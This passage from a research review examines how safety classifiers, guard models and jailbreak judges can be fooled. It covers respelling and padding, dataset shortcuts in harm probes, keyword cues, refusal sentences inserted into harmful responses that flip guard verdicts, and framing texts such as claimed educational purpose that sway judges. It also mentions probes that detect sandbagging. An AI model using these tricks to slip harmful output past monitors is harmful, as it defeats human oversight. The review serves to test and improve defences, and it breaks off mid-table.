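Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, tested larger models, including one based on BERT, a pretrained language model. They respelled toxic words and added "distractors", which are harmless stretches of the comment repeated at its end. Together, these changes reduced the BERT model's recall from 0.91 to 0.60 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.72 to 0.34 on tweets.

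Most of that loss came from the respelling. With distractors alone, recall fell only to 0.88 on Wikipedia comments and 0.65 on tweets. The distractors were weak padding, though, because they only repeated words the comment already contained.

The proposed defence was a model that learns to recover the original word from a respelled one by using the surrounding text. When words were respelled and distractors were added, a classifier built on this model had a recall of 0.60 on Wikipedia comments, about the same as BERT, and 0.39 on tweets, slightly higher than BERT. Distractors alone reduced the classifier's recall on Wikipedia comments from 0.89 to 0.81, a larger drop than BERT's, but its AUC fell only slightly, from 0.973 to 0.965.

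Training on altered comments helped more, raising recall on altered Wikipedia comments to 0.77 for BERT and 0.73 for the denoising classifier. Averaging the two models' probabilities gave 0.80, still well below the 0.91 BERT achieved on unaltered text. The training also lowered BERT's F1 on unaltered comments by about 5%.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw and Google later adopted a character-level approach. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads raw bytes and so needs no fixed vocabulary. On English comments with up to half of the letters altered, it ranked toxic comments better than the older Perspective model and two other baselines at every level of distortion, although all the models got worse. The robustness tests also covered mixed languages and identity terms, but not padding. The model went into service in December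 2021 for ten newly added languages, while English stayed on the earlier system.

Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Updates to Perspective had already made the published scores from the 2017 and 2018 tests out of date, and after the closure nobody will be able to rerun those tests on the live service.

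### What carried over to guard models

The specific numbers don't apply to guard models. A spam filter gave each word a fixed weight, so it made sense to count how many added words would get a spam message through. In a guard model, a word's effect depends on its context, and the same word can count for or against a text. The early toxicity tests also used very short texts. A typical tweet in Gröndahl and colleagues' data had about 20 words, so with 30 words of padding the harmful share was still about 40%. A guard model may have to detect a harmful request that makes up 1% of a document.

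The distinction between prevalence and presence also applies to guard models. Chen and colleagues report that these models, too, lose recall when harmless text surrounds a harmful sample. They used neutral Wikipedia text as padding, so an attacker may not need anything like a list of good words.

Training on padded examples helped in most of these studies, but it carries a risk for guard models. Lowd and Meek padded the spam but not the legitimate email. A guard model trained on such data could learn to treat length as a sign of harm, much as the spam filters had learned to treat random dictionary words as a sign of spam. Wittel and Wu had already called for a study of how retraining on padded spam affects the false positive rate.

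## Do jailbreak detectors recognise harm or familiar datasets?

Researchers who train jailbreak detectors usually take harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets. Common sources are AdvBench, which contains 520 harmful instructions, and Alpaca, which contains ordinary requests. A classifier trained on these two can label a prompt correctly by identifying which dataset it came from, so any difference between the datasets other than harmfulness is a potential spurious cue.

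A spurious cue can be as small as a full stop. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts end with any punctuation. A classifier using only the final punctuation separated the two datasets with an AUC above 0.99. The same classifier would have done no better than guessing on HarmBench, another collection of harmful prompts, because none of the HarmBench prompts in the study end with punctuation. Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation before training any probes, but most differences between datasets are harder to find and remove.

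### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, measured how much worse a detector does on datasets it was not trained on. Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets such as passwords. For testing, Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17. Of these, six contain only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones and six both.

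A prompt's source dataset alone is a strong predictor of whether the prompt is labelled malicious. Based on the sizes of these datasets, a classifier that scored each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset would classify about 90% of prompts correctly and have an AUC of about 0.97.

Fomin trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and tested it in two ways. In five-fold cross-validation, the standard method, the researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part a classifier trained on the other four. Every dataset then appears in both the training and the test data. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

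The AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. The share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outscored a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Probes on three other models showed the same kind of drop:

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
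| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The gaps are as Fomin reports them. The rounded AUCs for the smallest model give a gap of 16.9.) The two smallest models did worst, but beyond them, larger models did not do better. Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUC of only 0.910 in the leave-one-dataset-out test.

Six of the datasets have an official test set, which allows a comparison for each of the six. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset.

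| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Office emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulative and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
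| Deepset | Injections, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

When the Enron emails were left out of training, the probe's false positive rate on them rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, probably because the benchmark's other emails come mostly from collections of injection attacks. With few harmless emails in its training data, the probe could have learned that email format is a sign of an attack.

Some of the drop comes from scores that shift between datasets. The best threshold was 0.01 for some left-out datasets and 0.73 for another, so a probe could rank the prompts within a dataset well and still score them all too low. These shifts also lower the overall AUC, because it compares prompts across datasets. But the ranking within some datasets was also poor, with AUCs for the six mixed datasets ranging from 0.655 to 0.994. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, describes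 another evaluation, Gate AI, that also leaves out one dataset at a time. It uses a single threshold throughout to test whether that threshold still works on new data.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out what the classifier had learned, Fomin trained another probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that converts activations into a long list of features, with only a few active at a time, which people can often interpret. The probe gives each feature *j* a weight *w*(*j*). Fomin retrained it with each dataset *i* left out and compared the new weight, *w*(*j*, without *i*), with the original:

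retention of *j* = smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of *w*(*j*, without *i*) / *w*(*j*)

Here is how this works for three invented features and three datasets:

| Feature | Weight, all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.90 |
| Email header | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 0.03 |
| Numbered list | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | −0.4 | 0 (from −0.2) |

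The role-play feature keeps at least 90% of its weight whichever dataset is left out. Nearly all of the email feature's weight comes from dataset B. The list feature's weight changes sign when dataset C is left out, and Fomin sets negative values to zero.

Fomin classes a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure varies a lot with the cut-off, from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama features were much more common in malicious prompts than in harmless ones, so anyone who only counted how often they appeared would have taken them for real signs of an attack. One of those six kept just 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset.

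Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Mosscap accounts for six of the 14 shortcuts and supplies nearly all the benchmark's attempts to extract a password. A feature that detects requests for a password would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, even though those requests are what make the prompts malicious.

Removing all 14 features only lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features contained the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Ozmen and Majumdar found the same when they removed the turn count from their jailbreak predictor.

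### Dataset identity and the remedies that failed

Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with the sparse-autoencoder features and 89.1% with the raw activations, against 5.6% for guessing. A harm probe could therefore use this information, but the result doesn't show that it does. Even a perfect harm detector could tell many of these datasets apart, since an attempt to extract a password and an office email differ in more than format.

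A more informative experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the dataset. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by about 0.02. If the predictive directions had contained nothing about harm, removing them should have raised accuracy or left it unchanged. The effects on individual datasets were much larger, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail (malicious emails) and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent (injections in tool outputs). The signs of an attack and of a dataset seem to overlap, so it is hard to remove one without damaging the other.

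This was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B:

| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise activations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Give small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
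| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these seven methods comes close to closing the gap. Fomin tuned them only moderately, and the first gave quite different results from one run to the next. All seven also use only the prompts already in the benchmark, so they don't add what the Enron result suggests was missing, such as more harmless emails.

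### Harmful structure without harmful content

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used probes on three open models to look for the cues themselves. The paper was withdrawn in November 2025 because of errors in the experimental procedure. Wang and colleagues published a revised version with the same conclusions in July 2026. Given that history, the general pattern deserves more trust than any single number.

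A classifier that counts n-grams, which are short sequences of words, performed about as well as the probes. High accuracy on these datasets therefore doesn't require understanding what a prompt means.

Wang and colleagues then trained probes with Alpaca as the harmless data and BeaverTailsEval as the harmful data. The probes were more than 99% accurate on these two datasets but caught only 34% to 43% of AdvBench. Fomin's probe, which used the same layer of one of the same models, caught 90.8% of AdvBench without training on it. The most obvious of several differences between the studies is that Fomin trained on 16 datasets and Wang and colleagues on two. Phrasing may also explain part of the failure. Alpaca and AdvBench both consist mainly of commands, while BeaverTailsEval contains many questions, so the probes may have learned to treat commands as harmless. In WildGuard's training data,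 commands are instead associated with harm.

The language models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, which the probes had failed to do. When asked whether each prompt was harmful, the models classified more than 99% of AdvBench as harmful and at least 99.8% of Alpaca as harmless.

In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues used a language model to replace the harmful terms in prompts with harmless words that looked or sounded similar, such as "book" for "bomb", while keeping the sentence structure. Three kinds of classifier, all using the activations of Gemma-3-4B, were 99% accurate on the original data but only about 23% to 30% accurate on the cleaned prompts, most of which they wrongly flagged as harmful. After a further rewrite that changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to 82.7% for a linear classifier and 90.2% for a small neural network. Phrasing therefore seems to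 have caused many of the false alarms.

However, swapping in similar-sounding words turns the cleaned prompts into requests that nobody would make and that resemble nothing in the training data. The rewrite may also have helped by making the prompts sound more like Alpaca, which a language model wrote.

XSTest is a more natural test. Its harmless prompts use alarming words in innocent senses, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. The probes wrongly flagged roughly 40% to 80% of these prompts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes also often flag harmless biology questions because of their technical vocabulary.

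### Keywords in guard models

Guard models train on larger and more varied data than most of these probes, but Tasawong and colleagues found keyword cues in them too. They searched the training data of two guard models, WildGuard and NemoGuard, for words associated with each label, using a measure called local mutual information:

LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) · log [*p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*)]

The first factor is how often the word *w* occurs with the label *y*, and the second is how much the word raises the probability of that label. The measure strongly favours common words. Suppose half of all words come from harmful prompts. A word that makes up 1% of the text, with 80% of its uses in harmful prompts, has an LMI of 0.008 × log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.0038. A word that makes up 0.01% of the text and occurs only in harmful prompts has an LMI of about 0.00007.

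Common words tend to reflect style more than harm. In WildGuard's data, the five most strongly linked to the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words linked to the harmful label included "write", "create" and "the".

Tasawong and colleagues first gave the guard models WildGuard and NemoGuard meaningless lists of words. Both generally flagged more lists as the number of harmful-associated words grew, and flagged fewer lists of random words. The researchers then added safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard missed 20 of these prompts and NemoGuard missed 135, compared with about 5 and 40 expected from their recall on the unaltered benchmark. Recall therefore fell from about 99% to 97% for WildGuard and from about 94% to 80% for NemoGuard. This is a much weaker form of the good-word effect seen in spam filters.

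They also compared WildGuard's precision (the fraction of its flags that are correct) and recall on six benchmarks with each benchmark's share of associated words.

| Data | Safe prompts: safe / harmful words | Harmful prompts: safe / harmful words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard training data | 33% / 17% | 10% / 34% | – | – |
| XSTest | 29% / 13% | 36% / 14% | 98% | 92% |
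| WildGuardTest | 18% / 28% | 11% / 35% | 93% | 85% |
| JailbreakBench | 4% / 31% | 3% / 34% | 69% | 99% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7% / 26% | 7% / 25% | 58% | 96% |
| ToxicChat | 11% / 24% | 9% / 31% | 57% | 91% |
| OR-Bench | 15% / 30% | 18% / 28% | 40% | 99% |

Tasawong and colleagues point out that WildGuard had its best precision on XSTest, the only benchmark whose safe prompts resemble those in WildGuard's training data. But the XSTest results are also the best evidence against a pure keyword explanation. Its harmful prompts are full of safe-associated words, so a keyword counter would miss most of them, yet WildGuard caught 92%. On WildGuardTest, precision was still 93%, even though the safe prompts contain more harmful-associated words than safe-associated ones. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains, so these figures are hard to compare across benchmarks.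 The keywords clearly influence WildGuard's scores, but they don't seem to decide most of its verdicts.

Finally, they tried to subtract the influence of the keywords with a method called counterfactual inference. The system scores the prompt, shuffles its words to destroy the meaning, scores the shuffled version, and subtracts part of that second score:

adjusted score = *f*(prompt) − α · λ · *f*(shuffled prompt)

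Here α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of associated words in the prompt. With α = 1, correcting for harmful-associated words raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. The best F1 was 80.8%, up from 79.6%. Moving the threshold also trades recall against precision, so most of these changes are not much of a gain. The gain may be small partly because a shuffled prompt still contains all its words, including any that name a weapon or a drug, so the correction removes real evidence of harm as well as the spurious cue.

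### When removing words removes the evidence

The same difficulty affects any test that deletes words. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports the largest such effect. Removing highly predictive words from the prompts reduced the AUC of probes on several language models from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper concludes that the probes are sophisticated keyword counters.

The result supports a weaker conclusion, because the most predictive words in a set of harmful prompts probably include some of the words that make the prompts harmful. Deleting "explosives" from a request for help making explosives may leave a harmless prompt, which a good classifier should score lower.

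Loss of evidence also can't explain an AUC below 0.10, because a probe with no evidence left would score 0.5. An AUC below 0.10 means the probe ranks the harmless prompt above the harmful one in more than 90% of pairs, so the altered prompts must still differ in some systematic way that the probe scores in the wrong direction. The deletions may have changed harmful and harmless prompts differently, in which case the test partly measures the effect of the editing.

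*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found smaller drops for probes that detect bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered the AUC by 8 to 38 points. Some of that text is good evidence, since an instruction to do badly is relevant to whether a model is sandbagging, but a probe that needs to see the instruction won't detect sandbagging that happens without one.

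*The Illusion of Intent* includes a second test that avoids this problem. Its harmless and malicious prompts use the same vocabulary but differ in intent, so a probe can't tell them apart by vocabulary alone. Ordinary probes showed weaknesses on this test too, and training on such pairs helped in a small pilot.

### New attacks and different labels

A drop in performance on a left-out dataset could also mean that the dataset contains a new kind of attack, or that its creators defined "malicious" differently. Neither would show that the classifier had learned to recognise datasets.

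Fomin provides some evidence about new attacks in a further test that left out one whole category of attack at a time. Recall on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on one set of harmful requests had clearly helped with the other. For jailbreaks, recall fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%, and for injections hidden in emails, documents and tool outputs, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 61.6%. For jailbreaks and injections, then, training on other datasets from the same category had hardly helped. Perhaps the probe had learned the peculiarities of each dataset. But the categories are broad, and one of the two jailbreak datasets is multilingual, so each dataset may be a new kind of attack to a classifier trained only on the others.

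Novelty alone doesn't explain why detectors miss attacks. Neither set of probes was trained on InjecAgent, but the probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its injections, while those on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Differences in labelling are a concern in a benchmark this broad. A plain-language version of *When Benchmarks Lie* on the forum LessWrong defines malicious inputs to include attempts to manipulate an agent or extract a secret, harmful requests of any kind and "inappropriate usage". Existing detectors use narrower definitions, and Llama Guard and Llama Prompt Guard 2 each did well on the task its developers had built it for. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the harmful requests in the benchmark but only 15.2% of the attempts to extract a password, while Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.7% of the harmful requests and 100% of the password attempts.

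The gap also appears within datasets that contain both classes, where the source doesn't determine the label. It averaged 12.5 points on five of these (Fomin left out the sixth, which is 95% malicious), so single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't rule out labelling differences between datasets as a cause, because a classifier trained on part of a dataset also learns how that dataset's creators decided what counts as malicious.

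Labelling is a weak explanation for why a detector misses plain harmful requests. Fomin's probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench, but Llama Guard caught 97.4% of AdvBench and HarmBench combined, and therefore at least 94% of HarmBench. Wang and colleagues' comparison with direct questioning leads to the same conclusion for AdvBench.

Not every probe fails on new datasets, either. Llorente-Saguer trained probes on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, for 12 small models, and tested them on datasets they had not seen. Averaged over the models, the AUC was:

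| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (other prompts) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

A probe that mostly counted alarming words should do worse against XSTest than against Alpaca, but these probes did slightly better. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts, they caught about 80% of the harmful ones. This is hard to reconcile with the false positive rates that Wang and colleagues found on XSTest. Removing the punctuation cue and choosing the best layer on separate data may have helped. The test was also easier than Fomin's, since every prompt was a single English request with no jailbreaks or injections.

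### Designs that separate harm from its source

The most useful tests change only whether a prompt is harmful while keeping its source or wording the same, or change something else while keeping the harm the same. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses JailbreakBench partly because it contains harmful and harmless prompts on similar themes, so a classifier can't do well by recognising the topic or the dataset. WildGuard's precision on it was 68.8%, or about 45 false alarms for every 99 harmful prompts caught, which is a worse result than its recall suggests.

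The same study tests prompt-injection detectors on two new datasets, one of which takes its harmless prompts from NotInject, where they contain words typical of injections. A detector that does well on the other, ordinary dataset but raises many false alarms on the NotInject prompts is probably reacting to those words. The test removes no words from the prompts, so missing evidence can't explain the false alarms.

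*Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that all the prompts in one published set of jailbreaks made the same harmful request and differed mainly in the text added to it. A detector could have scored well on this set by learning that one request. The paper introduces a replacement set of 850 different requests and tests each with and without added jailbreak text. A detector that catches only the versions with the added text has learned to recognise the attack's form, while one that catches both versions is responding to something in the request.

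To rule out labelling differences as the explanation, researchers would need to relabel every dataset under one policy, or at least check that people or a strong model agree with the labels. To rule out new attacks, they would need a second, independent dataset for each kind of attack, so that they could keep one in the training data and test on the other. Fomin's benchmark has only a rough version of this second control, and none of these studies combines both.

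Inserting a cue into a prompt or response without changing the harmful content avoids several of these problems. The correct label stays the same and no evidence is removed, so if the verdict changes, the inserted text must have caused the change. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) uses this design to test whether guard models react to refusal phrases. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) uses a similar design on harmless prompts, varying single words and the position of a task.

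## Do layout and stock phrases change the verdict?

Several experiments from 2026 kept the content of a text fixed and changed only its wording, its layout or the text next to it. Adding one sentence reduced a widely used guard model's detections by more than half, while similar changes barely affected other classifiers.

### Refusals as a sign of harmlessness

*When Refusal Looks Safe*, from August 2026, examines guard models that check a chatbot's responses. To train these models, developers need both harmless and harmful responses to harmful prompts. They often get the harmless ones from a safety-trained model, which mostly refuses, and the harmful ones from a model without that training, which mostly complies. As a result, refusal and harmlessness are correlated in the training data.

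The researchers counted how often this happens in two datasets that label refusal and harm separately. WildGuardMix is the training data of WildGuard, and GR-Train is the training data of GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The counts cover responses to harmful prompts only.

| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
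| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A classifier that labeled every refusal unharmful and every other response harmful would be right on 89% of these responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. In GR-Train, refusals make up 87% of the unharmful responses and 0.6% of the harmful ones. By the same calculation used for length, a refusal divides the odds of harm by about 158. WildGuardMix has no harmful refusals, so its labels set no limit on how far a refusal should lower the harm score.

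Treating a refusal as harmless works well for responses that only refuse. But a response can refuse and then give the harmful help anyway, and these datasets have almost no examples of that.

### Flip rates and control sentences

The researchers inserted short refusals into harmful responses and left everything else unchanged. They tested nine guard models from six families, mainly on the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest. The three inserted sentences, based on the most common refusals in WildGuardMix, were a plain refusal, one with an apology and one with a friendly greeting. The main measure is

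flip rate = harmful responses that the guard flags at first but passes after at least one of the three insertions / all harmful responses

The flip rate can't exceed the guard's recall, because a response that the guard already misses has no correct verdict to lose.

A flip alone doesn't show that the guard reacted to the refusal. Any inserted sentence makes the response longer and moves the harmful text further down, which might be enough to change a borderline verdict. The test also counts a flip if any of three insertions causes one, which raises the rate because each insertion is another chance. The researchers therefore repeated the test with three control sentences in the same position: one announced the requested information, one remarked that the topic involved safety, and one stated an unrelated fact about geography. The flip rate for these controls estimates how many flips come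 from inserting a sentence of any kind.

These are the results with the sentence at the start of the response:

| Guard model | Recall before insertion | Flip rate, refusals | Flip rate, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
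| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard's rate was 37.72% for refusals and 0.71% for controls. By itself, the refusal with an apology produced the full 37.72%. WildGuard had originally detected only 67.4% of the harmful responses, and that one sentence made it miss 56% of those.

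The controls matter most where the effect is small. With Llama Nemotron Safety Guard, the geography sentence alone flipped the verdict on 5.0% of the responses, a higher rate than two of the three refusals produced. Without that control, the model's 5.6% flip rate with a refusal would look like a mild refusal shortcut. For the 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, the refusals added only about two percentage points to the control rate.

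WildGuard's flip rate also rose as the inserted refusal became more complete. The closing words of the plain refusal, which mention the request but don't decline it, flipped no verdicts. The opening words flipped 4.6% of verdicts, and the whole sentence flipped 21.4%. An apology alone flipped 7.1%. WildGuard therefore seems to respond more to the meaning of a refusal than to particular words, whereas Tasawong and colleagues found keyword effects in prompts.

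One possible explanation is that the guard mistakes the whole response for a refusal. This can be tested on the five guards that give a separate verdict on whether a response refuses. The explanation accounts for many of WildGuard's errors but few of Qwen3Guard 8B's. When an inserted sentence flipped the harm verdict, it also changed the refusal verdict to "refusal" in 62% of cases for WildGuard and 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B.

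### Position, model size and Aegis2

Moving the refusal to the middle or end of the response did not remove the effect. On WildGuardTest, WildGuard's flip rate was 19% in the middle and 20% at the end. On the test set of Aegis2, another safety dataset, it was between 55% and 59% at the start, middle and end. Llama Guard 3 1B was most affected by a refusal at the end, with flip rates of 24% and 39% on the two test sets. But the paper reports controls only for the start of a response, so some of the flips at other positions could come from the insertion itself.

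In each of the three families with a smaller and a larger version, the smaller version's flip rate was 6 to 7.5 points higher, averaged over both test sets and all three positions. Two individual settings were exceptions, one for GuardReasoner and one for Llama Guard 3.

The two Nemotron guards, which had the lowest flip rates, trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 harmless responses written by a language model. Some refuse directly, while others offer different help, explain the risks or change the subject. A guard trained on them has to recognise harmless responses that contain no stock refusal.

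This could explain the low rates, but the comparison isn't controlled. The guards also differ in their base models and training methods, and the study didn't train the same guard on both kinds of data. WildGuardMix lacks harmful responses that contain a refusal, and the added responses don't supply them. If Aegis2 also has few of them, a refusal in its data would still be strong evidence that a response is harmless, and something else must have kept the guards from relying on it.

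### Switching off the components involved

The researchers also tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. Their method, sparse complementary masking, gives an on/off switch to each attention head and each MLP neuron, two kinds of small component inside a language model. It then compares two copies of the guard with opposite switch settings, so that a component that is on in one copy is off in the other. The kept copy should give the guard's normal verdicts on ordinary responses, and the discarded copy should give the wrong verdicts that inserted refusals had caused. If *m* is the list of switches, the method minimises

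loss = 10 · error of the kept copy (*m*) + error of the discarded copy (1 − *m*) + 10 · penalty on the number of components switched off

Only the switches change during this process. For most guards, the researchers used 300 responses with inserted refusals, plus 75 genuine refusals and 75 compliant responses to preserve normal behaviour. GuardReasoner's outputs include reasoning, so it needed a different comparison, between two inserted refusals, only one of which had flipped the verdict. The researchers then permanently switched off the components assigned to the discarded copy, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total.

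Across the seven guards that didn't train on Aegis2 data, masking reduced the average flip rate for refusals at the start of a response from 16.39% to 3.44%. Their average control rate before masking was about 4.2%, so little of the refusal effect seems to remain. The improvement carried over to the other two positions, although the switches were set using only refusals at the start, and to BeaverTails, a dataset not used for the masking, where the average fell from 17% to 4%. The smaller GuardReasoner improved least on WildGuardTest, from 21.7% to 11.7%.

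Some of this gain probably comes from the guards flagging more responses overall. Average recall on unaltered WildGuardTest responses rose from 71.6% to 76.7% while F1 stayed at about 75%, so precision fell. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the reported figures imply that precision fell from about 70% to 56%.

The flip rate can also fall because a guard has stopped working. When the researchers switched off only neurons in WildGuard, its flip rate at the start of a response fell to zero, but its recall dropped to 30%. Any test of such a remedy therefore needs to measure recall and false positive rate on unaltered text as well as the flip rate.

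### Judges that score jailbreaks

Researchers use safety judges to decide whether a jailbreak has produced a harmful response. Output classifiers do the same task, and some judges are guard models. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 600 JailbreakBench responses, half harmful and half refusals. They placed one of nine fixed texts before or after each response and left the response itself unchanged. The texts included disclaimers, moral reflections, token refusals and claims of an educational purpose.

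They measured flips as a share of the responses that a judge had classified correctly at first. On that measure, WildGuard's 37.7% in the refusal study would be 56%. They also scored the unaltered text three times with most judges to find out how often a judge disagreed with itself, which they call the noise floor. (For Llama Guard 4 they had to estimate it from repeated scoring of the altered text.)

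| Judge | Token refusal | Claimed educational purpose | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

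The eighth judge was a simple keyword matcher, included as a baseline. A false announcement of help made it flag every refusal it had previously passed.

Most of the language-model judges changed few verdicts, and the two that changed many reacted to different texts. Their errors were mostly repeatable, so running the same judge several times helps little. Taking the majority of three scores reduced GPT-4o-mini's flip rate for the token refusal only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

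Changing the instructions helped much more. The general instructions already told GPT-4o-mini to judge content instead of tone, and to treat a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe. Shorter instructions to check only for specific, usable harmful content cut the flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. The model was the same in both cases, so the weakness depended on the instructions.

The control sentences in the refusal study measure the effect of adding a sentence. The noise floor comes from scoring the same text again, so it measures only random variation. The other added texts partly make up for this. A moralising ending flipped none of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on harmful responses, so adding text is not enough on its own to flip them. But the token refusal also presented the content as hypothetical, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test the refusal and the hypothetical framing separately.

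The largest effects came from texts that make a claim, such as saying that the material is for a course, which is arguably part of the content. Texts that changed only the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. These rates are above the noise floors, but the individual effects didn't pass the paper's corrected test for a shift in one direction. Some texts made judges stricter. The moralising ending moved 16 harmful responses from "safe" to "unsafe" on Llama Guard 4 and none the other way.

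Two people checked the verdicts by labelling a sample that included 100 flips, of which 90 were errors by the judge. The other ten were responses that the benchmark had wrongly labelled as refusals. About 60% of all responses end mid-sentence, and the chat models used as judges are small or mid-sized, so the rates may not apply to complete responses or to the strongest models.

A format can also make a judge flag safe responses as harmful. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese questions and answers, tested the guard model PolyGuard on responses in three role-play formats. PolyGuard flagged between 98.66% and 99.95% of the safe responses. It also caught most of the harmful responses in these formats, but a classifier that flags nearly everything would do so even if it couldn't detect harm.

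### Harmless inputs that injection defences reject

In training data for prompt-injection defences, the injected instruction often comes late in the prompt and contains stock wording about overriding earlier instructions. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* tests whether defences have learned to treat this position and wording as signs of an attack. Some of the defences are separate detectors, while StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune the main model to ignore injected instructions. These two aren't strictly classifiers, but they learn from similar data and can fail in a similar way.

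For the position test, the researchers put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt. These are the refusal rates on questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark:

| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
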